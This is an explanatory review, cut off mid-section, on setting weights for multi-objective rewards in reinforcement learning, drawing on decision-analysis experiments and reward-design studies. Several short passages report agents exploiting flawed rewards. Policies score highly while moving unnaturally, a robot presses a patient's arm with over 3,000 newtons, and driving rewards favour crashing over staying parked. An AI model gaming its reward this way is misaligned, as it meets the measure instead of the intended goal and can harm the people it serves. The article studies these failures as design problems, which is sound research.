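The reason for CorrGRPO's gains is also unclear. Under GRPO, the advantages in a group always have a standard deviation of 1. In the programming task, the total reward can't exceed 1.5, so under CorrGRPO that standard deviation is at most 0.75 unless some rewards are negatively correlated. Any KL penalty then has relatively more influence. The researchers observed that the models' outputs often stayed more varied during training, which they think helped. Testing GRPO with all its advantages multiplied by a constant would show how much of the gain depends on correlations.

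The size of a shared divisor can matter. In *GDPO*'s tool-calling experiments, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation cut the share of correctly formatted responses from 76% to zero, even though the ranking of responses within each group stayed the same.

### A few models for every weight

All these methods train one model for one set of weights. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, study which weights a developer should choose so that a few models can serve users with different preferences. Their algorithm, PALM, aims to produce a small set of models that includes a nearly optimal one for each weighting.

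PALM starts with a grid of candidate weights that is even in ratios instead of differences. For two objectives, one weight is 1 and the other is 0 or one of the values

α, α(1+μ), α(1+μ)², …, 1

The algorithm then divides each pair by its sum. In one experiment α was 0.2 and μ was 0.4, which gives 13 pairs. The weights on the first objective are 0, 0.17, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.43, 0.5 and their mirror images up to 1. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, and most steps on this grid change it by the same factor, 1.4. On an evenly spaced grid, steps near the ends change the exchange rate much more than steps in the middle. For example, going from 0.1 to 0.05 halves a weight, while going from 0.5 to 0.45 reduces it by a tenth.

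PALM trains models for only some of the points on the grid. It uses the scores at tested weights to calculate an upper limit on the best score at untested ones, as the regret-based search of Botros and colleagues does for robot paths. If an existing model scores close enough to that limit, PALM skips the point. Otherwise it trains a model at the weight with the largest possible shortfall. At the end, PALM removes models that the others make unnecessary.

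Kim and colleagues prove that for every set of weights w, some model in the final set scores at least

(1 − ε) × (best possible score at w) − δ

where ε is at most 2μ, and δ is at most 3dαR + 2μF. Here d is the number of objectives, R is the largest possible sum of the absolute average rewards, and F is the largest possible penalty for departing from the original model. The number of models is at most

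d·(2 + (6/μ)·ln(1/α))^(d−1)

This worst-case limit is very loose. With two objectives, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows 556 models and guarantees 80% of the best score minus δ. In the experiments, one to six models were enough to achieve much smaller losses.

The guarantee applies to the rewards as the developer has scaled them, so PALM needs normalization too. On mathematics problems with rewards for helpfulness and brevity, raw helpfulness ranged from −25.4 to 11.1 and raw brevity from 0 to 0.73. The researchers estimated these ranges once, from 500 prompts, and used them for every model. After normalization, equal weights made one raw unit of brevity worth 50 raw units of helpfulness.

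They compared PALM with evenly spaced weights by the largest percentage shortfall from a model trained specifically for the user's weights:

| Task | Models in the final set | PALM | Evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: helpfulness and brevity | 2 | 2.5% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics: helpfulness and brevity | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety: helpfulness and harmlessness | 2 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
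| Safety: helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| General assistance: four qualities | 3 | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| General assistance: four qualities | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

The percentages aren't comparable between tasks, because they depend on where each reward scale has its zero. PALM also had a larger training budget. For mathematics, it trained about ten models and kept the best combination of three, while the even grid used only three models in total. A fairer comparison would train ten models at evenly spaced weights and keep the best three.

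In a test closer to this comparison, the researchers ran PALM's search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid, with similar numbers of training runs. On the safety task, the results with three or four models were practically the same as with PALM's own grid. On a task with three objectives and five models, the largest shortfall was 4.1% with the evenly spaced grid and 0.02% with PALM's. How much the grid matters depends on the task, and some of PALM's advantage comes from looking at the trained models before deciding which to keep. For the four qualities, the grid had 14,911 points, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 models.

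The safety task also provides an example of near-duplicates. The researchers blended the outputs of two trained models according to the weights, without further training, and asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The response was that it depends on one's perspective when all the weight was on the first reward, and that killing them is not wrong when all the weight was on the second. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gave almost the same text as the second response, plus a few garbled words. The weights selected by PALM, 0.70 and 0.30, gave the response that people generally consider it wrong.

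This is a single prompt, but it shows that the midpoint of the weights can be a poor guide to the behaviour in between. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about users who set weights themselves. Someone who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness might enter 0.75 and 0.25 and get a model that behaves quite differently from what they intended.

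## Experiments on people who are asked for weights

Since at least the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts have asked people for weights, usually to help them choose among a few cars, jobs, apartments or public projects. They compare the options by a weighted sum of each option's scores on several attributes (the field's word for objectives). Designers train agents with the same kind of sum, so these experiments show how well people can supply its weights.

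### How a weight should follow its range

Analysts usually apply range normalization first, so a weight covers the whole distance from an attribute's worst value to its best. If that distance grows, the weight has to grow too. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the rule. If the range of an attribute with weight w becomes T times as wide and the other ranges stay the same, the new weight should be

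w′ = T·w / (T·w + 1 − w)

If an objective's range grows by a factor T, the ratio of its weight to each of the other weights should also grow by T. Suppose the delivery robot's owner gives parcels and energy a weight of 0.5 each when energy use ranges from 2 to 12 kWh. If the worst policy used 22 kWh instead, the range would double and the weight on energy should rise to 0.667, which keeps the exchange rate at 6 parcels per kWh.

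The range sensitivity index measures how much of this adjustment people make. It comes from von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, and it compares odds, which are w/(1−w):

index = (stated new odds − old odds) / (required new odds − old odds)

In the example, the odds for energy should go from 1 to 2. An owner who leaves the weight at 0.5 has an index of 0, and one who raises it to 0.667 has an index of 1. A weight of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 and an index of 0.5. The same weight of 0.6 gives an index of 0.67 when calculated from the odds for parcels, which fall from 1 to 0.67 but should fall to 0.5. Values from different experiments are therefore only roughly comparable.

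### Three ways to ask

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, explains them with an example about jobs. The starting salary ranges from $25,000 to $35,000, and the yearly vacation ranges from 5 to 25 days in one version and from 10 to 20 days in another. A person would hear questions like these:

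- **Direct importance:** How important is vacation compared with salary?
- **Swing:** Imagine a job that pays $25,000 and gives you 5 days of vacation. Would you rather raise the salary to $35,000 or the vacation to 25 days? If the better improvement is worth 100 points, how many is the other one worth?
- **Trade-off:** Going from 5 to 25 days of vacation matters exactly as much to you as going from $25,000 to what salary?

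Suppose someone answers $29,000 to the last question. If each dollar is worth as much as any other dollar, and each day as much as any other day, the weight on vacation should be 40% of the weight on salary, because $4,000 is 40% of the salary range. This values a day of vacation at $200. If vacation ranged only from 10 to 20 days, the same person should answer $27,000, which would halve the ratio to 20%. A swing answer should also drop from 40 points to 20.

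When people were asked directly how important each attribute was, they barely adjusted their weights to the attributes' ranges. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports Fischer's index values for this adjustment as 0.12 for direct importance questions, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation is that weights follow the ranges more closely when a question makes people compare differences in value across attributes. People can answer a direct importance question without looking at the ranges, even if the researcher has printed them on the page.

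*An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013) found a similar order. Swing and trade-off weights were more sensitive to ranges than direct ratings and weights from the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that compares attributes in pairs. Lin had hoped that a bottom-up version of that method would fix this low sensitivity, but it did not.

Trade-off questions also produce biased weights. In Fischer's experiments, people gave the most important attribute more weight when answering them than when using the other two methods. *Inconsistent Trade-Offs Between Attributes* (1993) adds that people give an attribute more relative weight when they answer in units of that attribute. The robot's owner might accept losing 4 parcels to save a kilowatt-hour, but ask for a saving of only 0.2 kWh to make up for one lost parcel. A kilowatt-hour is then worth 4 parcels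 when the owner answers in parcels and 5 when the owner answers in kilowatt-hours.

### What people do when a range changes

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested their rule on 24 psychology students, four of whom could not follow the instructions. The students used SMART, a method that gives the least important attribute 10 points and the others multiples of that. They weighted six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a natural gas plant, and were told explicitly to take the ranges into account. The researchers then changed one range in each problem and asked for all the weights again. For example, break-ins per year ranged from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other.

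Of the 40 revised weights, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and five did not move. Only one was correct. One student should have raised the weight on environmental damage from 0.27 to 0.43 but lowered it to 0.23. But many of the required changes were only a few hundredths, so ordinary variation between two answers to the same question may explain part of this result.

For their second experiment, the researchers therefore chose a much simpler problem and a larger change. They showed 69 students three cars that differed in heaviness and got 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon. Mileage started with a weight of 0.667 and heaviness with 0.333, a ratio of 2 to 1. The students were then told that the mileage of every car had doubled. The difference between the lowest and highest mileage grew from 20 to 40 miles per gallon, so the ratio should have become 4 to 1 and the weight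 on mileage 0.8. In one group of 34 students, 24 answered that the weights should stay the same, and five gave the right answer. The researchers told the other group that the weights had to change. Fourteen of these students changed them in the wrong direction, 13 gave weights that did not add up to 1, and only one was right.

Lowering the weight was the wrong direction, but someone thinking about fuel would have good reason to do it. A driver's fuel bill depends on gallons per mile. Over 100 miles, the best of the original cars uses 6.7 gallons less than the worst, but after the invention the difference is only 3.3 gallons. The scores in the question, however, implied that each extra mile per gallon was worth the same. Thinking about fuel also does not explain why 24 students wanted no change.

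Later experiments found some adjustment, but still too little. According to Monat, von Nitzsch and Weber measured index values from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. At that mean, the robot's owner would raise the weight from 0.5 to 0.57 if the energy range doubled, instead of to 0.667. Von Nitzsch and Weber found a smaller bias when they inferred the weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly. Monat also lists 2005 results from Gedenk and Sattler, who measured values from 0.07 to 0.73, again with a mean of 0.34.

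In *Gamified Environmental Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Aubert, Lienert and von Helversen (2022) built a game about wastewater that drew attention to the ranges, and collected answers from 174 participants in the game and in an ordinary version. People learned about the objectives in both versions and found the game more entertaining, but they did not adjust their weights enough in either.

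Adjusting the weights too little does not always change the decision. The turbo mode switched the delivery robot from C to D when the weights stayed equal. If the owner had adjusted them with an index of 0.34, the exchange rate would have fallen only to about 3 parcels per kWh, and the robot would still have followed C. In the first experiment of Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, the best option under the students' revised weights differed from the best option under the correct weights in only three of 40 cases.

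### When people judge whole options

People can also reveal an exchange rate without stating weights. They rate complete options, such as a CD player that costs $100 and takes an hour to fetch, and the researcher calculates from the ratings how many dollars make up for an hour. This number should not depend on the ranges, because an hour is worth the same whether the other stores are near or far.

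Beattie and Baron used ratings of this kind in 1991, and in five of their six experiments the ranges had no effect. Monat lists this among the failures to adjust for range, but Baron presents it as encouraging because the exchange rates stayed constant. Baron's reading fits the rule better, because if the exchange rate stays constant while a range doubles, the weight on the normalized attribute has changed by the right amount. The ranges did have an effect in the other experiment, which used arbitrary scores for leadership and interpersonal skills. Participants could judge what a score meant only by comparing it with the other scores, so it was reasonable for the range to influence them.

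Later results made Baron more pessimistic. Mellers and Cooke found range effects even for attributes with an obvious meaning, such as an apartment's distance from campus. In one of Baron's experiments, 53 people imagined buying a $90 CD player from a store an hour and a half away, and stated the most they would pay for it at a store half an hour away. They valued the hour saved at about $16, but at about $29 when the product was a $270 television. People seem to judge an amount of money as a proportion of the price, which makes their exchange rate between money and time depend on the size of the numbers as well as the range.

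Ranges can influence purchases too. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory. Price increases that widened the range led to more purchases, because each dollar counted for less when the prices were further apart. Somerville estimates that the average participant became willing to pay around 17% more. This is a harder problem than badly worded questions, because it suggests that people may not have one fixed exchange rate that we could find by asking better questions.

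Questions about public policy produce similar inconsistencies. Baron cites a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, who asked people what they would pay for car safety devices. On average, people offered only 20% more for a device that reduced the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that reduced it by 4 in 100,000. If a government divided each payment by the reduction in risk, the value of preventing one injury would be 2.5 times as high for the weaker device as for the stronger one.

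### A 1% price difference that decides a purchase

Monat shows how much damage a missing adjustment can do. A buyer is choosing among three cars and gives price a weight of 0.7 and the other attributes 0.1 each:

| Attribute | Weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7 | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
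| Style (0–10) | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Range normalization on a scale from 0 to 10 gives the Cavalier 10 points for price and the Accord 0, although their prices differ by only about 1%. The Cavalier wins with a weighted total of 7.0, compared with 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord, even though both other cars are at least as good as it on everything except price.

The exchange rates explain the result. With a weight of 0.7 on price spread over a range of $200, the Accord's combined advantages over the Cavalier are worth $86. But the buyer was probably thinking of car prices in general when calling price so important. Monat supposes that this buyer would consider $12,000 excellent and $20,000 terrible, and that mileage runs from 12 to 35 miles per gallon. With the same weights on those ranges, the Accord's advantages are worth about $880, far more than the extra $200 it costs.

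The buyer would have to lower the weight on price from 0.7 to about 0.18 to keep the same exchange rates on the narrow ranges. The Accord scores 10 on everything but price and the Cavalier scores 10 only on price, so the Cavalier wins as long as the weight on price is above 0.5. The weight falls below 0.5 only if the index is at least 0.63. The average index in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments was about half that, and the Cavalier would narrowly win even with Fischer's swing weights, which had an index of 0.62.

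### Fix the ranges or drop the word "importance"

Monat proposes keeping importance weights but no longer taking the ranges from the available options. The analyst asks the buyer to name an excellent price and a terrible one from experience, and uses these as the ends of the scale. In the example, the original weights then give the Accord 5.5 points, the Saturn 5.0 and the Cavalier 4.9.

Monat tested this method against swing weights on ranges taken from the options. The first experiment had 42 participants and used the same three cars at prices around $23,000. Two more used televisions and electric guitars. In each case, one product was better than the other two on everything except price, and the prices differed by about 4% at most. The table shows how many participants' answers led to the ranking that Monat considered correct:

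| Ranking | Fixed ranges and importance weights | Ranges of the options and swing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accord above both other cars | 100% | 97.6% |
| Saturn above Cavalier | 100% | 85.7% |
| Panasonic above both other televisions | 100% | 100% |
| Sony above Hitachi | 100% | 76.7% |
| Rickenbacker above both other guitars | 100% | 100% |
| Fender above Gibson | 97.6% | 95.1% |

In the car experiment, participants for whom the two methods disagreed gave price a median swing weight of 0.33, compared with 0.11 among the others. Monat concludes that the first group had not lowered the weight enough for a price range of only $200. Two thirds of all participants preferred the importance questions, and about a fifth preferred the swing questions.

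The test favours Monat's method, though. The Cavalier cost $100 less than the Saturn and was worse by one mile per gallon and one point of style, and a buyer might sensibly prefer to save the $100. On a scale that covers $10,000 or more, a difference of $100 hardly affects the total, so fixed ranges were almost certain to put the Saturn first whatever the participant wanted. Monat also told participants to disregard the cars on offer when they stated how important each attribute was, and nobody checked whether their weights suited the ranges they had named. The prices that participants called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If two buyers both consider $18,000 excellent and give price the same weight, but one calls $30,000 terrible and the other $60,000, a dollar counts 3.5 times as much for the first buyer.

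Monat replies to this kind of objection that people already have ranges in mind. Someone who says that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money may be thinking of up to 1,000 lives and up to $100,000, and will protest if an analyst applies the statement to trillions of dollars. Monat admits that this needs testing. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had suggested something similar in 1978 to explain why students refused to change their weights. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others. Monat objects that they never asked people for the ends of that range.

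People may also have a social reason to resist adjusting the weights. If every bridge design far exceeds the safety standard, the rule may give safety a tiny weight. An analyst knows that this weight reflects only the small differences in safety between the designs, but an official may not want to sign a document in which safety appears to hardly matter. With fixed ranges, safety can keep a large weight without affecting the choice much.

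Weber and Borcherding reviewed much of the same evidence in 1993 and drew the opposite conclusion, advising analysts not to use methods that rely on judgments of importance. Monat calls this conclusion unfounded. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had considered both solutions. Analysts could fix ranges that cover all plausible options, or they could stop saying "importance" and ask how much more someone would like one improvement than another.

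An analyst can do both by fixing the ranges and then asking swing questions about them. Normalization divides by the range and a swing weight multiplies by it, so the two cancel and leave the exchange rate the person meant. An importance weight stated without a range omits the multiplication. Monat cites several groups that combine the two methods, but is mistaken in objecting that they correct for the range twice. Monat did not test the combination, which would have been a fairer comparison than swing weights on a range of $200.

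### How the starting point affects the answer

Even a question that states its ranges clearly can bias the answers. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or idea one meets. SMART starts with 10 points for the least important attribute, while swing weighting starts with 100 for the most important improvement. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) compared the two methods among university students choosing a means of transport, and found that they produced different degrees of anchoring. A third method, which compares every attribute with both the most and the least important one, gave higher weights to the more important attributes and lower weights to the less important ones.

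Trade-off questions have no starting number, but the analyst has to choose a reference attribute to trade the others against. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested whether this choice affects the weights. Their 336 participants each answered several versions of an apartment problem with three attributes. They expected that using the most important attribute as the reference would raise the weights of the most and least important attributes and lower the weight of the middle one, and that using the least important attribute would do the reverse. They report a significant anchoring effect and found that using both references reduced it.

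Anchoring can distort the scores before anyone asks about weights. A weighted sum gives every extra parcel the same value, but an analyst may first ask the robot's owner which number of parcels is halfway in value between 40 and 100. The owner may choose a lower number if the analyst suggests starting from 60 rather than 80. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) studied this procedure with 320 participants. The starting point changed the shape of people's value curves and the total values of the options. Leaving out the suggestion or adding an opposite one reduced the effect.

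The same paper cites Jacobi and Hobbs on a related bias that appears when analysts split an attribute into parts. People tend to start from equal weights and adjust too little, so the parts together receive more weight than the undivided attribute would. If the robot's owner had to weight damage to parcels, damage to furniture and near-collisions separately, safety would probably count for more than if the owner weighted it as a single attribute.

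The same person gives different weights when asked by different methods. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2001), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, asked people on the internet to use five methods on problems the participants had made up themselves. The weights still differed, so unfamiliarity with the problem cannot fully explain the differences.

Checking answers against each other may help. If someone considers one illness half as bad as a second, and the second half as bad as a third, they should consider the first a quarter as bad as the third. Baron asked 63 people for three such comparisons at a time, with the mildest condition always half as long or half as likely as the next one. On average, the third answer was about 6% too high. The computer then showed which way each answer could move, and people chose which ones to change until all three agreed. One ratio that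 should have been 0.5 averaged 0.526 before this step and 0.505 after it. Consistent answers can still be wrong, but the owner of a robot with three objectives could check exchange rates in the same way.

### From car buyers to reward designers

None of the participants in these experiments were designing rewards. Many were students answering hypothetical questions, and their answers had no consequences for them. A designer can train an agent, watch what it does and correct the weights, which may catch an error as obvious as the Cavalier. Designers may also be more used to thinking about scales than psychology students are.

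The arithmetic is the same, however. A designer who normalizes two rewards and then sets the weights by general importance is in the same position as the car buyer. The errors could also be larger, because rewards often differ in scale by much more than the ranges in these experiments. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt never more than doubled a range. With equal weights and an index of 0.34, doubling a range makes the exchange rate wrong by a factor of 1.5. Making it 20 times as wide, with the same index, would make the rate wrong by a factor of 2.7. The index might change, though, since people may notice a factor of 20 more easily.

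Car buyers also choose from a short list, so a moderately wrong weight often doesn't change which car they choose. On a smooth Pareto front, however, almost any error in the weight changes the policy.

Swing questions work well for comparing trained agents. The robot's owner can see that the policies range from 40 to 100 parcels and from 12 to 2 kWh, and can say which improvement matters more. Before training, these ranges may be unknown, and the reward code shows only the reward for each step. A trade-off question such as "How many parcels a day would you give up to save one kilowatt-hour?" avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing the full range.

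This works for parcels and kilowatt-hours, but not for the learned rewards that developers use to train language models, because few people could say how many points of helpfulness make up for one point of harmlessness. Beattie and Baron's experiments suggest that people would judge such scores by whatever range they saw, as participants did with arbitrary leadership scores. A developer could instead show people actual responses from the low and high ends of each reward and ask which improvement matters more.

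## How designers choose reward weights in practice

Designers mostly find their weights by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues found the same among eight teams that had published papers on self-driving cars. All eight reported starting with a weighted sum and changing its weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably.

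These groups are small, and their answers describe how people work but don't show whether the resulting weights are good. Booth and colleagues therefore also watched designers work.

### Thirty experts and four numbers

In one study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant chose the reward for a step spent in each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The return was therefore a sum of the time spent in each state, weighted by these rewards.

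In a study by Booth and colleagues, 97% of participants added other incentives to their reward, although a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough. The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and found that 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

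One participant chose a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is only hungry, so it earns 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, a round trip earns roughly 0.5 on each step there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −0.05 on each step back. That averages 0.71 per step, so the agent does better by going to eat. If the food is nine steps away, the average falls to 0.50, and lower still if the agent gets thirsty before it arrives, as it usually will, so its best policy is to keep drinking. The same participant had warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water.

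Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was to be in, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Like importance weights, these judgments leave out the amount involved, which here is the number of steps.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess had overfitted their reward to a particular algorithm. Their test was lenient, counting a reward as overfitted if another one the participant had tried did better with any of three algorithms, even by as little as four steps without hunger per episode. In a clearer case, a participant tried the rewards (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1) but submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100). With the DDQN algorithm, the first set produced 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, and the second produced 1,031. Divided by 100, the second set is (−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1), which is close to the first.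 Multiplying all rewards by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can evidently stop an algorithm from finding that policy.

Weights that work in one system may fail in another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them, then changed the learning rate or the discount factor and ranked them again. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12. Some of the disagreement arises because changing the discount factor changes the task itself. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward nine steps away counts for 0.2% of its value.

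### Eight weights for a moon landing

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. Participants could watch pairs of recorded flights for which an expert had marked the better one, and they all saw the returns their weights gave these flights. Six of the 11 also saw an alignment score, which measures how often the flight the expert preferred has the higher return. The score is 1 if the returns always agree with the expert's choices and −1 if they always disagree. Without ties, agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6.

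Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of flights for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. In the second group, one participant's agents succeeded 99% of the time and the other four participants' agents never did, so one more good result there would have removed much of the difference. The reported p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) had also found that the score helped 11 practitioners, but they only had to choose between finished rewards.

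The individual weights show more than the averages. These are the final choices of two participants, the first from the group without the score and the second from the group with it:

| Term | First participant | Second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 |
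| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |
| Alignment score | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Landings on the pad | 0% | 100% |

The weights on crashing and landing are identical, so the difference must come from terms that look minor. If the main engine counts as 1 for each step it runs, running it for 100 steps subtracts as much from the first participant's reward as a safe landing adds. That reward's larger penalty for tilting may also have mattered. The reward that failed was the one that agreed better with the expert. The agreement score is based only on recorded flights, and an agent may get its highest return from a kind of flight that nobody recorded.

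Other weights could vary widely without hurting performance. Four of the 11 participants had success rates of at least 99%, and in their rewards a safe landing was worth 1, 1, 3 and 200 times as much as avoiding a crash. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, found that changing the weight on distance from the target by three orders of magnitude also made hardly any difference when the reward did not penalize effort. Adding an effort penalty introduced a trade-off, and too large a weight on it made the arm fail at its task.

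### Automated trial and error

Some researchers now leave the adjusting to language models. The model writes several rewards as code, agents train on each, and the model revises the best one after reading the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and finds that later rounds bring smaller improvements. It suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and the models mainly adjust the coefficients.

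High scores did not ensure sensible behaviour. Of 67 policies for making a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but they also wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place and still scored about as well on the walking and crawling benchmarks, so the benchmark rewards were at fault. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automated tuning is therefore limited by the quality of the measure used to select the best result.

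### How many kilometres is a collision worth?

Designers can audit weights without training an agent. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and examined the rewards of ten in detail. For nine of these, they could calculate the return of a car that stays parked and of one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

They then asked how often a car could crash before the reward would favour leaving it parked. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash halfway. The reward is indifferent when

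G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1−p)·G(crash)

where G is the return of a trip. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km route, and a collision costs 100 points. A successful trip earns 10, a crash halfway earns 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked earns 0. The reward is indifferent at 9.5 successful trips per crash. Together with the 5 km driven before the crash, that makes 100 km per collision, which is simply the ratio of the two weights. The audit thus converts published weights into an exchange rate that people can judge.

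None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16- to 17-year-old Americans. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would have been acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, to which road safety standards don't apply. The others were research prototypes, and a low penalty doesn't show that the trained cars crashed often. If a car can avoid a collision by braking for a moment, even a small penalty can be enough to make it do so.

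Designers also have a practical reason to set penalties low, since an untrained agent that loses 100,000 points per crash may learn never to leave the parking space. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low weight on collisions and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They propose finding that value by measuring every objective in money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1, one expected death would offset 11.6 million kilometres.

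### Exchange rates in published rewards

The same conversion works for other systems. *HERALD* (2026) gives the reward of a language model that searches a collection of documents and cites them in its answers:

R = 1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c − 0.04t − 0.80v − 0.55h − 0.004ℓ

Here a is answer quality, g is how well the sources support the answer, c is compliance with output rules, t measures tool use, v is the number of invalid actions, h is the share of seven warning flags that the answer triggers, and ℓ is length. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and each tool call adds one unit to t, a perfect answer offsets 29 calls, and an invalid action lowers the reward as much as 20 calls do. One warning flag lowers the reward by 0.55/7, or 0.079, so triggering it raises the total reward if doing so improves answer quality by more than 7 points out of 100. *HERALD* adds separate penalties for three violations.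 The penalty for answering without searching is 1.6, more than a perfect answer adds to the reward. A perfect answer offsets 288 units of length, so the length penalty is strict if ℓ counts tokens but has little effect if it counts sentences.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a simulated robot arm a reward of 1 for each unit of distance it moves closer to its goal and subtracts 0.2 for each step it spends inside an obstacle. An arm that passes through the obstacle in two steps therefore loses 0.4, while one that takes ten steps loses 2. The researchers had first tried ending the episode at a collision, but without their additional safety reward, an arm trained that way learned to collide every time.

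For the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, Muslimani and colleagues list default weights of 1 on progress along the track, 0.5 on gaining ground on nearby opponents and −0.5 on the squared difference in speed at a collision. If the units are metres and metres per second, the penalty for hitting a car at a difference of 10 metres per second cancels the reward for 50 metres of progress, and at 20 metres per second it cancels the reward for 200. The progress and gaining-ground terms also overlap. With two opponents nearby, driving one metre further earns 1 for progress and 0.5 for each opponent, which is twice the reward for the same metre on an empty track.

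### A fusion reactor without a plain weighted sum

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to control the shape, position and electric current of the plasma together, using the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak, an experimental fusion device that confines hot plasma in a ring. They converted each error in these quantities into a unitless quality between 0 and 1, then combined the qualities with weights.

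The conversion still needs a scale. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, set it with two reference errors called good and bad. Quality is 1 at or below the good error and 0.1 at the bad one. Between and beyond them it is

q = 2 / (1 + 19ᵘ), with u = (error − good) / (bad − good)

For the plasma's shape, the default values were 0.005 and 0.05, and a narrower setting used 0 and 0.025. Read as metres, these give:

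| Shape error | Quality, default | Quality, narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Reducing the error from 0.5 cm to zero adds nothing to the reward under the default setting but adds 0.29 under the narrow one. Reducing it from 5 cm to 2 cm adds 0.45 by default but only 0.17 under the narrow setting. The choice of the two reference errors therefore changes the rate of trade-off between shape and current, even with the same weights.

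In simulations of a simple task, the narrow setting cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. In a harder task, the agent had to bring together two X-points, places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma vanishes. Training from the start with a narrower reward for their position raised the error from 0.67 to 1.20 cm, because the untrained agent was so far from the target that small improvements hardly changed its reward. Training with the default values first and the narrow ones afterwards reduced the error to 0.29 cm. Accuracy in shape and current was slightly worse than after equally long training on the default values, though with five runs each these differences could be due to chance.

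Tracey and colleagues combined the qualities with a function called SmoothMax:

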